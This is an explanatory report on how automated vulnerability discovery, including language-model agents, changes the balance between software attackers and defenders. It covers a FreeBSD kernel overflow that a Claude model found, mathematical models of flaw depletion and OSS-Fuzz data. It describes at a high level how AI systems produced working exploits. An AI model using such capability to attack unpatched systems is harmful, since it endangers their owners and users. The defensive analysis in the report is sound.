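# What automated vulnerability discovery shows about software security against stronger attackers

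## Why software security has leaned on scarce attackers

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break a security rule, such as by reading other people's files or taking control of the machine. Large programs nearly always contain some. For most of computing's history, finding them was slow manual work. A researcher read the code, guessed where it might fail, and built an input to test the guess. Automated vulnerability discovery gives some or all of that work to machines. Fuzzing, one long-established form, means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Engineers later built fully autonomous systems for public contests, and since early 2026 agents running on large language models have found serious flaws in widely used software with little human help.

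The same search for vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. Software owners have long relied, mostly without saying so, on a shortage of people with both the skill and the time to do this search. Machines now reduce that shortage for both sides, so their results give some measure of how much of the old safety came from sound construction and how much came from nobody looking.

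### One flaw, from coding error to installed update

Computer memory works like a long row of numbered boxes. Suppose a program sets aside boxes 1 to 8 for a visitor's name, and boxes 9 to 12 hold the location of the next instruction to run. If the program copies in a twelve-letter name without checking its length, the last four letters replace that location, and the visitor can influence what the computer does next. Programmers call the reserved space a buffer and this mistake a buffer overflow. It is a type of memory-safety error, in which a program reads or writes memory outside the space it reserved. C and C++ leave the length check to the programmer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that operating systems, web browsers and core utilities consist largely of C and C++ code.

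The free operating system FreeBSD had an error of this kind for more than seventeen years. Its kernel, the core program that controls the machine, can share files with other computers over a network. When a request arrives, one routine rebuilds the request's header in a 128-byte buffer so that it can check the signature. Fixed fields take up 32 bytes, leaving 96 for a credential supplied by the sender, which can be as long as 400 bytes. The routine copied the whole credential, so it could write up to 304 bytes of the sender's choosing past the end of the buffer.

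A coding error becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can reach it. Here the copy happened before the signature check, so the sender did not need to log in. However, only kernels with a particular authentication module loaded were vulnerable (FreeBSD, 2026).

Tenable, a security company, had already found the same mistake in MIT's network software, in a routine with a nearly identical name, the same 128-byte buffer and the same 400-byte limit (MIT, 2007). MIT's first patch still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, the size of the fixed header fields, and MIT issued a corrected patch the next day after engineers at the University of Michigan and Sun Microsystems noticed. The two routines look alike because they share an ancestor. FreeBSD's *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC* (2008) describes the new code as based on an old implementation from Michigan.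 According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), MIT had repaired its branch by then, but FreeBSD took in the unrepaired one.

The flaw entered the FreeBSD kernel in November 2008. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, until 19 March 2026, when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reported it to FreeBSD's maintainers. One of the company's Claude models had found it. Carlini attached working exploits. An exploit is an input or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to reach an attacker's goal, in this case full control of the server from across the network. In the email, which appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Carlini wrote that a plain overflow of this age "feels like something that would have been caught", but put the chance of being right at about 99%.

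Johnston wrote a patch on 24 March that adds the missing length check (*rpcsec_gss*, 2026), and FreeBSD published it with the advisory on 26 March. The flaw also has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The copy kept by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, contains little more than a type code, a date and a paragraph of description (*CVE-2026-4747*, 2026).

FreeBSD offered no workaround, so every administrator of an affected server had to install the update and restart the machine to be protected. From the day of the advisory, the flaw was an N-day, a vulnerability already disclosed or patched but still present on systems that lack the fix. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the patch gap. Attackers can use this time because a patch shows where the error was. According to flyingpenguin, an outside group called Calif.io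 asked an older Claude model for an exploit for this flaw and had two working ones three days after the advisory, with about four hours of work.

### The scarcity assumption

Anyone could read the FreeBSD code during those seventeen years, and MIT's account of the same mistake was also public. A competent person could have found the flaw with existing techniques by spending an afternoon or a week on an old file-sharing routine, but apparently nobody reported it in that time.

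Thomas Ptacek spent fifteen years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. In his essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (30 March 2026), he argues that sound engineering had protected software, but so had "a scarcity of elite attention". The belief that skilled attackers are too few and too busy to examine most software can be called the scarcity assumption.

Ptacek uses font code to show where expert attention went. Drawing letters on a screen is complicated and has nothing to do with passwords or permissions, yet a browser runs its font code on data that any web page can supply. Top exploit developers therefore learned in minute detail how font libraries arrange their memory. The knowledge was tedious and useless elsewhere, but a browser was a valuable, high-status target. Flaws tend to occur along the path that outside data takes through a program, and someone has to trace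 that path by hand. A browser was worth the labour, but a router, a printer or the database at a regional hospital mostly was not. A criminal who broke into one of those might win a ransom, but a reliable attack on the Chrome browser was worth more, so the best people worked on Chrome. Ptacek claims that every IT department in North America built this calculation into its budget, whether or not anyone there had stated it.

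The 2025 essay *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* calls this reliance on scarce attackers "secure-by-apathy". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) studies "trailing-edge organizations", which run on old software, employ too few security staff and struggle to follow best practice. They have the most to lose if attackers stop being scarce.

Maintainers also gave vulnerability reports special treatment because the skill to find vulnerabilities was scarce. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls telling new members of the Go programming language's security team that they could ignore any request from the public except a vulnerability report, because the reporter was sharing a rare insight and keeping it secret until a fix could ship. Valsorda now thinks the insight and the secrecy have both lost most of their value, because maintainers and attackers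 can each get the same insight from a language model.

Jericho, in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, agrees with the direction of Ptacek's forecast but disputes how much scarce talent protected software, since most hacking never required high-end flaws. Jericho notes that professional testers still take over company networks with old methods, and that layered defenses do nothing for a public website with an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor pass commands to the database behind the site.

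This rightly narrows the claim. Attackers who use known tricks were never scarce, and an organization that already falls victim to them loses little more when new flaws become easy to find. But the SQL example partly supports Ptacek. If nothing else protects the data, the owner is safe from such a flaw only until someone finds it, and Ptacek reports that Carlini's scripts found a flaw of this kind in Ghost, a popular publishing system.

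### What makes a search stronger

In this report, an optimizer is any process, human or machine, that searches for an input that achieves a goal. A lone researcher, a fuzzer and a thousand copies of a language model are all optimizers. A stronger optimizer finds more flaws with the same time or money.

If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a thousand, for example, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A searcher therefore gets stronger by making more attempts, which raises the chance of success, or by making each attempt cheaper, which lowers the expected cost.

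Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, by running the model Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old error, cost less than $50. They warn against quoting the $50 alone, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, although the other runs did produce several dozen more findings. Repeated runs are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to find the same bug, so the team gave each run a different file to start from.

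None of this helps when *p* is zero. An optimizer can also be stronger because it finds kinds of flaw that others miss however long they search. Carlini and colleagues describe a sixteen-year-old error in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that there are papers on how to do it. The error appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices. Ordinary video uses a handful, so a generator that varies ordinary files is very unlikely to produce such a frame. A reader who understands how the code counts slices can work out that the number matters. The flaw was minor, and the team thought it would be hard to exploit, but every earlier fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it.

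Commentators disagree about how much models can now find. In the Hacker News thread that pedro84 (2026) opened as *Vulnerability research is cooked*, the commenter m132 argues that the models in Anthropic's earlier write-up mostly matched code against known bad patterns. A researcher whom Ptacek consulted likewise expects "variations on well-documented themes" and doubts that models will reproduce techniques nobody has written down. flyingpenguin argues that the FreeBSD discovery was only retrieval, because the model's training text included MIT's 2007 fix. If that is right, retrieval was still enough to find a flaw that gives control of a server, and nobody had made the same connection for seventeen years.

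### Three questions for the evidence

If searching for flaws becomes cheap for everyone, repairs might eventually exhaust them, a process called depletion. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread, stavros, asks why an owner would not simply run the models and fix what they find until they can find nothing more. Aas (2026) reasons that a program has a finite number of vulnerabilities and each repair removes one, and estimates that projects with money and motivation might remove as much as 95% of theirs by the end of 2026. But the starting number is unknown, and new code brings new flaws, as repairs can too. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, observes that engineers tend to assume the rate of discovery will stay the same, and recalls that fuzzing has already proved that assumption wrong once.

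Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so it matters whether structural defenses hold. These are design features that rule out a whole class of errors or limit the damage from any one of them, such as memory-safe languages and sandboxes. Ptacek expects agents to get through stacked layers of isolation, arguing that each layer presents "an iterated version of the same problem". A friend of Ptacek's at a large vendor and staticassertion, a commenter in the Hacker News thread, both disagree. staticassertion describes a setup where an attacker would have to escape each of several nested barriers separately, and doubts that a model could do it. The FreeBSD case is limited evidence on this question because, by flyingpenguin's account, that kernel lacked two mitigations (measures that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it) that a modern Linux kernel has.

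Repairs also take time. FreeBSD's maintainers needed a week to deal with one excellent report. The Reformed Analyst argues that finding flaws, which used to take rare skill, is no longer the hard part, because security teams already have more raw findings than they can use and a larger supply of genuine ones adds to their queue. Aas expects projects without money, staff or a quick way to reach their users to become very easy to attack. For some of the equipment Ptacek has in mind, someone has to drive to the site and press a button to install a fix.

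## Models of how flaws run out and who gains from cheaper search

The classic argument that searching for flaws favours the attacker is a worked example in Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, imagined a product as large as Windows 2000 with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the list of informers on a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who must stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, and gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

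If a flaw takes *M* hours to find on average, the chance that *T* hours of random testing have found it is 1 − exp(−*T*/*M*). Paddy's chance is one in a million per flaw, and there are a million flaws, so Paddy can expect to find one in the first year. Brian's chance is 1% per flaw, so Brian can expect to find about 10,000. (Anderson printed 100,000 and 10%, which would need 100 million hours, but the argument holds despite the error.) Although Brian has done ten thousand times as much work, there is a 99% chance that Brian has missed the flaw Paddy found, which would let Paddy in.

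Anderson also considered what might help the defender. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers to expect one useful find a year. Their combined effort is still far smaller than Brian's, and Brian's chance of knowing about that bug stays at 1%. A single change might remove many flaws at once, such as a new compiler that deals with every stack overflow. Designers could also keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every flaw in it. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it makes work harder for the application developers they want to attract.

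### More hours for both sides

Paddy wins because Brian covers so little of the product. If Brian's hours rise a hundredfold, he has a 63% chance of finding any given flaw within the year. If they rise a thousandfold, he finds all but about 45 of the million flaws, and Paddy, still working 1,000 hours, has about a one in 22,000 chance of finding a flaw that Brian misses.

Paddy will usually get cheaper search too. If both sides search for *k* times as many hours, Paddy finds about *k* flaws in the year and Brian misses each of them with probability exp(−*k*/100). Paddy ends the year with about *k* × exp(−*k*/100) flaws that Brian does not know about.

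| Rise in hours | Share of flaws Brian finds | Paddy's private flaws if only Brian's hours rise | Paddy's private flaws if both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| ×10 | 10% | 0.9 | 9 |
| ×100 | 63% | 0.4 | 37 |
| ×650 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1 |
| ×1,000 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

Paddy gains from the first hundredfold rise in both sides' search hours and loses from every rise after that. However, Brian is no better off than at the start until both have multiplied their hours by about 650. Before that point, the number of flaws known only to Paddy falls from 37 to five, but this helps the army little because a single flaw can ruin it.

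The table also shows only year-end results. In this model, ten times the effort for one year has the same effect as the old effort for ten years, so Paddy's stock of private flaws always peaks at 37, after the equivalent of a hundred of the original years. With a thousandfold rise in effort, the peak comes about five weeks in. Paddy would hold dozens of private flaws in early February and almost none by December, and could use them in between.

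### When some flaws are easier to find

In practice testers find the easy flaws first, but Anderson made every flaw equally obscure to keep the example simple. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* uses a finding from software reliability research that after *t* hours of testing and repair, a large program still fails at a rate of roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. A program therefore needs about 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. Adams first saw this pattern in IBM's mainframe systems in 1985.

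If each failure exposes a new flaw, *K*/*t* is also the rate of discovery. Summing this rate from hour *T* to hour 10*T* gives *K* × ln 10, or about 2.3*K* flaws, whatever *T* is. When *K* is 100, testers find about 230 flaws between hour 1,000 and hour 10,000, and about 230 more between hour 10,000 and hour 100,000, for ten times the work. Anderson shows that this happens when flaws are spread evenly over tenfold bands of difficulty, with as many taking 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as 10,000 to 100,000. Each tenfold increase in testing then finds roughly one more band of flaws.

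Such a spread changes who wins. An attacker who tests for *A* hours against a defender's *D* hours can expect *K* × ln(1 + *A*/*D*) private flaws, so only the ratio of the two efforts matters. When *K* is 100 and the sides are equal, the attacker expects 69 private flaws, and still expects 69 after both increase their hours a thousandfold. Anderson also concludes, by a different route, that making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. Paddy, with a ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, would expect only 0.01 of a flaw, because Brian found the easy ones long ago. Paddy succeeded in the first example because it assumed that no flaw was easy to find.

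Defenders gain from both sides searching harder only if the bands stop somewhere. If the hardest flaws take about a billion hours each to find and *K* is still 100, the attacker's 69 private flaws fall only to 60 when both sides test for 100 million hours. They fall to 17 at a billion hours per side and to about one at three billion. Nobody knows where the bands stop in a real program, or whether they do.

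### Longer search and better search

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, looked for this pattern by running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost three hundred open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated larger fleets by dividing the time stamps in each run's records by the number of machines, so that 64 machines were treated as one machine running 64 times as fast. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so a real fleet would do worse.

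Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. On a Google benchmark of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Extra machines helped much more in finding the same flaws faster, and 512 machines needed less than a minute for what one machine did in five hours and forty minutes. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's fuzzers stop finding anything on 25,000 machines, and that Google then uses 2.5 million to find and fix five critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find about five more.

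A defender who has already run a tool extensively is therefore fairly safe from an attacker with the same tool and a similar budget. The evidence is strongest for code coverage (how much of a program the tests reach), because few vulnerabilities were found. Returns could also be worse than logarithmic or change partway. On three of six larger programs, AFL's progress was slower than that. On libxml2, a library for reading XML files, progress unexpectedly sped up, and a three-month run showed two phases of steady returns.

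Böhme and Falk explain the pattern with a simulation in which each doubling of difficulty adds the same number of flaws, as in Anderson's bands. They add that the law fails if all flaws are equally hard to find or only one is left.

They also held the fuzzer fixed, so their law covers only longer search. Cornelius Aschermann, a researcher who commented on their results, objected that a bug's difficulty is not fixed and that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the search needed by orders of magnitude. If a new method made every flaw ten times easier to find, it would be equivalent to using ten times as many machines, and the law would still apply. But a new method can also change which flaws are hard to find. The sixteen-year-old FFmpeg error, for example, was nearly impossible for fuzzers to find but not for a reader who understood the code.

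So the exponential growth in effort probably applies to each method separately, and a new method can start by finding flaws that take it little effort. AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each more capable model exposes a new long tail of flaws, and that this is why fuzzing never found all the flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it does fit the FFmpeg case. A long record of fuzzing is then good evidence that software is secure against an attacker who has a fuzzer, but weak evidence that it is secure against one who has a new method.

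### Sparse or dense

Security writers usually discuss depletion by asking whether vulnerabilities are sparse, meaning that fixing them noticeably reduces the number left, or dense, meaning that it does not. Bruce Schneier raised the question in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), while considering whether the US National Security Agency should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. If flaws are sparse, each repair may deprive China of one it could have used. If they are dense, the US and China will mostly find different flaws, so a repair does little to hinder either country.

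Schneier thought software flaws were plentiful but still wanted the NSA to fix nearly all the ones it found, because some flaws are easier to find than others, and one person finding a flaw suggests that someone else is close to finding it too. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

In a keynote at the Black Hat conference that year, Dan Geer, a security researcher at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, proposed that the US government buy up zero-day vulnerabilities and have them fixed. If flaws were dense, vendors would spend all their time patching, but Geer believed they were sparse enough for the purchases to work, according to the trade magazine CIO.

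Others divided the question. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that researchers can secure a particular project such as OpenSSL or Chrome by finding and fixing its flaws, but that the world has an enormous amount of other code, which changes fast. Geer (2019) reports that Dave Aitel, another security researcher, thinks the scarce resource is people who can turn flaws into weapons. This relies on the scarcity assumption again, so it gives little comfort if machines can do that work.

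*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to argue that some flaws always remain. Its argument rests partly on the proof that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). That limit applies only to procedures that must work for every program, and someone can still check one small program completely. An owner can therefore learn little from the argument about how many findable flaws a particular product has.

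In the models above, whether flaws are sparse or dense depends on the search effort as well as the program. Anderson's million flaws are dense if Brian searches for 10 million hours, because he leaves 99% of them in place. If he searched for a thousand times as long, they would be sparse.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Determining which situation a real program is in requires an estimate of the number of undiscovered flaws. One method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a fuzzer has run *n* inputs, and *f* distinct failures occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new failure is *f*/*n*.

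If an input triggers a certain flaw with probability *p*, the chance that the flaw stays hidden through *n* inputs and appears on the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it exactly once in *n* inputs is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is almost exactly *n* times as large when *p* is small. This holds for every flaw, so dividing the number of flaws seen exactly once by *n* gives roughly the chance that the next input reveals a new one. If ten million inputs have produced eight crashes that were each seen only once, the fuzzer should need a little over a million more inputs to produce a new one.

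This estimate measures how soon the same search will find something, not how many flaws there are. One hidden flaw that eight in ten million inputs would trigger gives the same estimate as eight million flaws that are each eight million times rarer. The estimate cannot predict what a different method would find. Even for one tool it is approximate, because many fuzzers keep promising inputs and vary them, which changes their odds of finding a flaw as they run.

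Rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same vulnerability, can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities a program has. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrows the method from biologists who count frogs. They catch and mark 41 frogs, then return a week later and catch 62, six of them marked. The marked share of the second catch should roughly match the marked share of the whole pond, so the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs. For software, two teams search the same program separately and compare lists. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50 and five are on both lists, the program has about 400.

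Biologists can also estimate a population from how quickly removal depletes it. If they remove 78 frogs from a pond in one hunt and 57 in an equally long second hunt, the fall in the catch implies that the pond began with about 290. Geer suggests treating a program's patches as such a series of hunts. If the patches keep coming at a steady rate, the flaws may be too dense for removal to make a difference.

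Both methods assume that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones, and a team has a 50% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding each hard one. Two teams would each find about 60 flaws, with about 25 in common, nearly all easy. The formula would then estimate 144 flaws in a program that has 10,100. High overlap between teams therefore does not show that few flaws remain. Low overlap is better evidence that many remain, provided the teams looked in the same places. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) proposed estimating the number of flaws from the rediscovery rate by assuming that finds are random and independent, but unequal difficulty breaks that assumption.

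Geer notes a partial fix from a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta on software design reviews, which is to group the flaws by difficulty and estimate the size of each group separately. This works only if at least two searchers find some of the same flaws in each group. Geer adds that software poses a further problem because the most skilled flaw-finders do not share what they find.

### How the balance scales

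Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, generalized the reversal in the table above. In their model, a program has *N* flaws, and each side finds a random set of them, in proportion to its effort, up to all *N*. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

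With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. If the defender spends at least as much as the attacker and the ratio of their budgets stays fixed, the attacker expects the most zero-days when the defender has found half the flaws. Beyond that point, more effort on both sides helps the defender.

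Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to guarding a border. A small defending army leaves gaps, and an attacker can break through by concentrating on one. Doubling both armies at first makes the breakthrough bigger, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point. Missile defence may never reach that stage, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can usefully fire only so many, so growth on both sides may simply favour the attacker. The result depends on whether the defender can ever cover everything.

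Eric Rescorla earlier argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender finds, so searching for flaws does little to protect anyone. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree when search effort is low but expect the argument to fail when it is high.

They apply the model to automated discovery by treating a better tool as more effort for both sides, which implies that automation helps attackers first and defenders later. But two sides using similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw the defender has also found is no use to the attacker. This might cancel the early harm, so they call the short-run effect ambiguous. In the long run, they expect automation to favour defence decisively if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

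Garfinkel and Dafoe say that correlated finds and diminishing returns do not change the basic pattern. This holds for a program with a fixed number of flaws that the defender can eventually exhaust. With Anderson's bands of difficulty, the defender's advantage may appear only after far more searching than any budget allows, and the attacker's stock of private flaws would stay flat for as long as anyone can observe it. Their count of flaws also leaves out damage, and one private flaw in a bank may matter more than fifty in a game. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the balance can refer to several outcomes, including the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack.

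### Three assumptions behind the defender's advantage

The reversal assumes that both sides increase their effort. If only Paddy's hours rise a hundredfold, Paddy ends the year with 99 private flaws instead of one. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, and the organizations that paper studies often do not. One possible reason, which Anderson takes from the economist Hal Varian, is that when protection depends on the total effort of everyone who uses a product, each user does too little and relies on the others. Defenders also have to divide their hours over all the code they run, so even with equal access to a tool they are at a disadvantage against an attacker who can spend every hour on one neglected driver.

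The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but Anderson writes that experienced testers know most bugs are in recently added code. Suppose programmers add 10,000 flaws a year to Anderson's product, as many as Brian finds. The total stays at a million, and Paddy's private stock climbs slowly and levels off at about 100. If both sides then search ten times as hard, the total eventually falls to 100,000 and Paddy's stock to ten. If programmers also add flaws ten times as fast, the total stays at a million and Paddy's stock stays at 100. In the long run, defenders gain only if finding flaws speeds up more than adding them does.

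Finally, Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as gone once the defender finds it, but vendors take longer to fix one. Adams found that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing over which department was to blame. In the 2001 example, Brian sends so many reports that Microsoft stops reading them.

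A published repair still leaves a patch gap, the time before users install it. Brian's 10,000 finds in the first year would mean 10,000 patches. If users take a month on average to install each one, about 830 publicly known flaws are open at any moment, and Paddy can use them without any testing. If Brian searches ten times as hard, the number rises to nearly 8,000.

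## The record of large-scale fuzzing

Fuzzing was the first method that made searching for vulnerabilities cheap for both attackers and defenders, because the leading fuzzers are free and run unattended on ordinary computers. Google has fuzzed widely used open-source software since 2016 and publishes the bug reports. Researchers have used these reports to study how old the bugs were and how quickly maintainers fixed them.

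### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Someone first writes a fuzz target, a short function that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the code under test, such as an image decoder. They usually also supply seed inputs, perhaps a few small, valid images. The fuzzer then repeats a loop, which *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) presents as a short algorithm. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool, makes a small change (a mutation) and runs the program on the result. If the program fails, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it. If the program runs normally but reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool for further mutation. It discards any other new input.

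The mutations are mostly blind, so the fuzzer makes progress by keeping inputs that get further than earlier ones. Suppose a decoder checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. Random guessing would need about 4.3 billion tries on average to get all four right. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success and always changes the right byte would need about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all.

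AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which made this approach popular, adds a few instructions at each branch in the program that record every jump from one block of code to the next and roughly how often the program made it. AFL sorts the counts into eight groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A move to a new group counts as new behaviour, and AFL ignores changes within a group. AFL++'s *Technical Details* reports a trial on GNU patch, a small program that applies edits to text files. Blind mutation reached 265 different jumps, while AFL's method reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs.

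Many memory errors do no visible harm when they happen. A program that reads two bytes past the end of a buffer will often keep running. Engineers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that stops it as soon as it misuses memory. For example, AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside a buffer, and MemorySanitizer catches the use of memory the program never filled.

One flaw can produce thousands of failing inputs, so the fuzzer has to remove duplicates. AFL treats a crash as new if the run included a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacked one that all earlier crashes shared. ClusterFuzz, the system Google uses to run fuzzers on many machines, also removes the parts of the failing input that aren't needed to trigger the crash. It then tests older versions of the program to find a range of changes that includes the one that introduced the fault. The maintainer receives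 a small file that triggers the bug and a short list of changes that may have caused it.

### From Unix utilities to a public service

Barton Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990, when they fed random characters to the standard utilities of several Unix systems and crashed at least a quarter of them. Michał Zalewski released the fuzzer AFL in 2013. By then Google had built ClusterFuzz to test its Chrome browser, and in December 2016 it launched OSS-Fuzz to fuzz open-source projects for free. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities.

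Fuzzing operating-system kernels required a different input generator, because a kernel takes requests from programs instead of reading a file. Google's syzkaller generates sequences of these requests, and a companion service, syzbot, runs it continuously. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in Linux, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. The FreeBSD file-sharing flaw remained after all of that testing.

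Google's OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to its project page. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,311 OSS-Fuzz projects in September 2025.

### How old the bugs were

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 public OSS-Fuzz reports on 316 projects, dated from May 2016 to October 2020. Bugs had a median age of five days when OSS-Fuzz reported them, and the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days. Of the bugs that maintainers fixed, 90% were fixed within 90 days, when OSS-Fuzz publishes a report even if no fix exists. An earlier study had put the median life of a vulnerability at 438 days.

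Most of the bugs were mild. About half (52%) mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 438 reports (2%) concerned writes past the end of a buffer, the type of error behind the FreeBSD flaw. Maintainers fixed those in a median of 2.8 days. Of all reports, 22% had no fix when Ding and Le Goues collected them. Many of these unfixed bugs were flaky, so the saved input did not reliably trigger them. Maintainers left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

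The five-day figure understates the age of many of the bugs. Ding and Le Goues dated each bug by the range of changes that ClusterFuzz had identified, and ClusterFuzz cannot look back beyond the versions it has tested. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, instead traced each fix back through the project's history to the change that had introduced the faulty lines. By this method, the median bug had existed for 324 days, and 47% of the bugs were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz.

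Keller and colleagues could trace an origin for only 8,114 of 44,102 reports, and a line of code is not always the same age as the bug in it. Even so, the two medians are consistent, because fuzzing catches mistakes within days in code it already tests but also finds a backlog of old bugs when a project first joins.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly fuzzing finds a project's backlog of bugs. It covers 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, most of them daily, in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second did in 20%. By the 26th session the share had dropped below 5%, and it then settled around a median of 2.19% for thousands of sessions. At one session a day, fuzzing would find a new bug in an average project on about eight days a year.

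Many of these later bugs probably come from newly written code. Keller and colleagues found that reports became rarer over time in 94.6% of projects. When they left out bugs that predated fuzzing, the share fell to 51.9%, so about half of the projects showed no decline in newly introduced bugs. Ding and Le Goues report that discoveries also come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, so a project with no reports for six months may still contain bugs that the same fuzzers will find.

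### Code that no target reaches

A fuzzer can test only the code that its targets call. GStreamer, the program that plays media on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub's security laboratory found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that fuzzing missed them because GStreamer had only two active targets, which reached about 19% of its code. OpenSSL had 139. The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, a library for an old document format, through which an attacker could take over a machine by persuading its owner to open a file. Ubuntu's document viewer includes the library by default, but OSS-Fuzz did not test it alongside the viewer's PDF code.

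Joining OSS-Fuzz can therefore give maintainers false confidence. Some feel "protected by Google", as the GitHub researcher puts it, even when their project no longer builds and is not being tested. Shirai and colleagues limited their 2026 study to projects with at least ten reported bugs, which excluded more than half of the 1,311. Some of the excluded projects had only just joined, but the researchers thought the rest were more likely to have a faulty set-up or shallow targets than no bugs. The share of code that fuzzers cover can also shrink as a project grows. In mbedTLS, an encryption library, the number of lines the fuzzers ran stayed almost constant while the program got bigger.

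People had to write the targets by hand, so in 2023 Google began using language models to write them. The model drafts a target, corrects it until it compiles, runs it briefly to remove obvious mistakes, and then separates crashes caused by the project from those caused by the target itself. Google (2024) reported that by January 2024 the new targets had found two vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. By November they had found 26. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) adds that the new targets had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, some of which had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

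One of the 26 was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Google's engineers believe that no existing human-written target could have found it. Another was in cJSON, a data-reading library, in a function that already had a human-written target, but the new target called the function in a different way.

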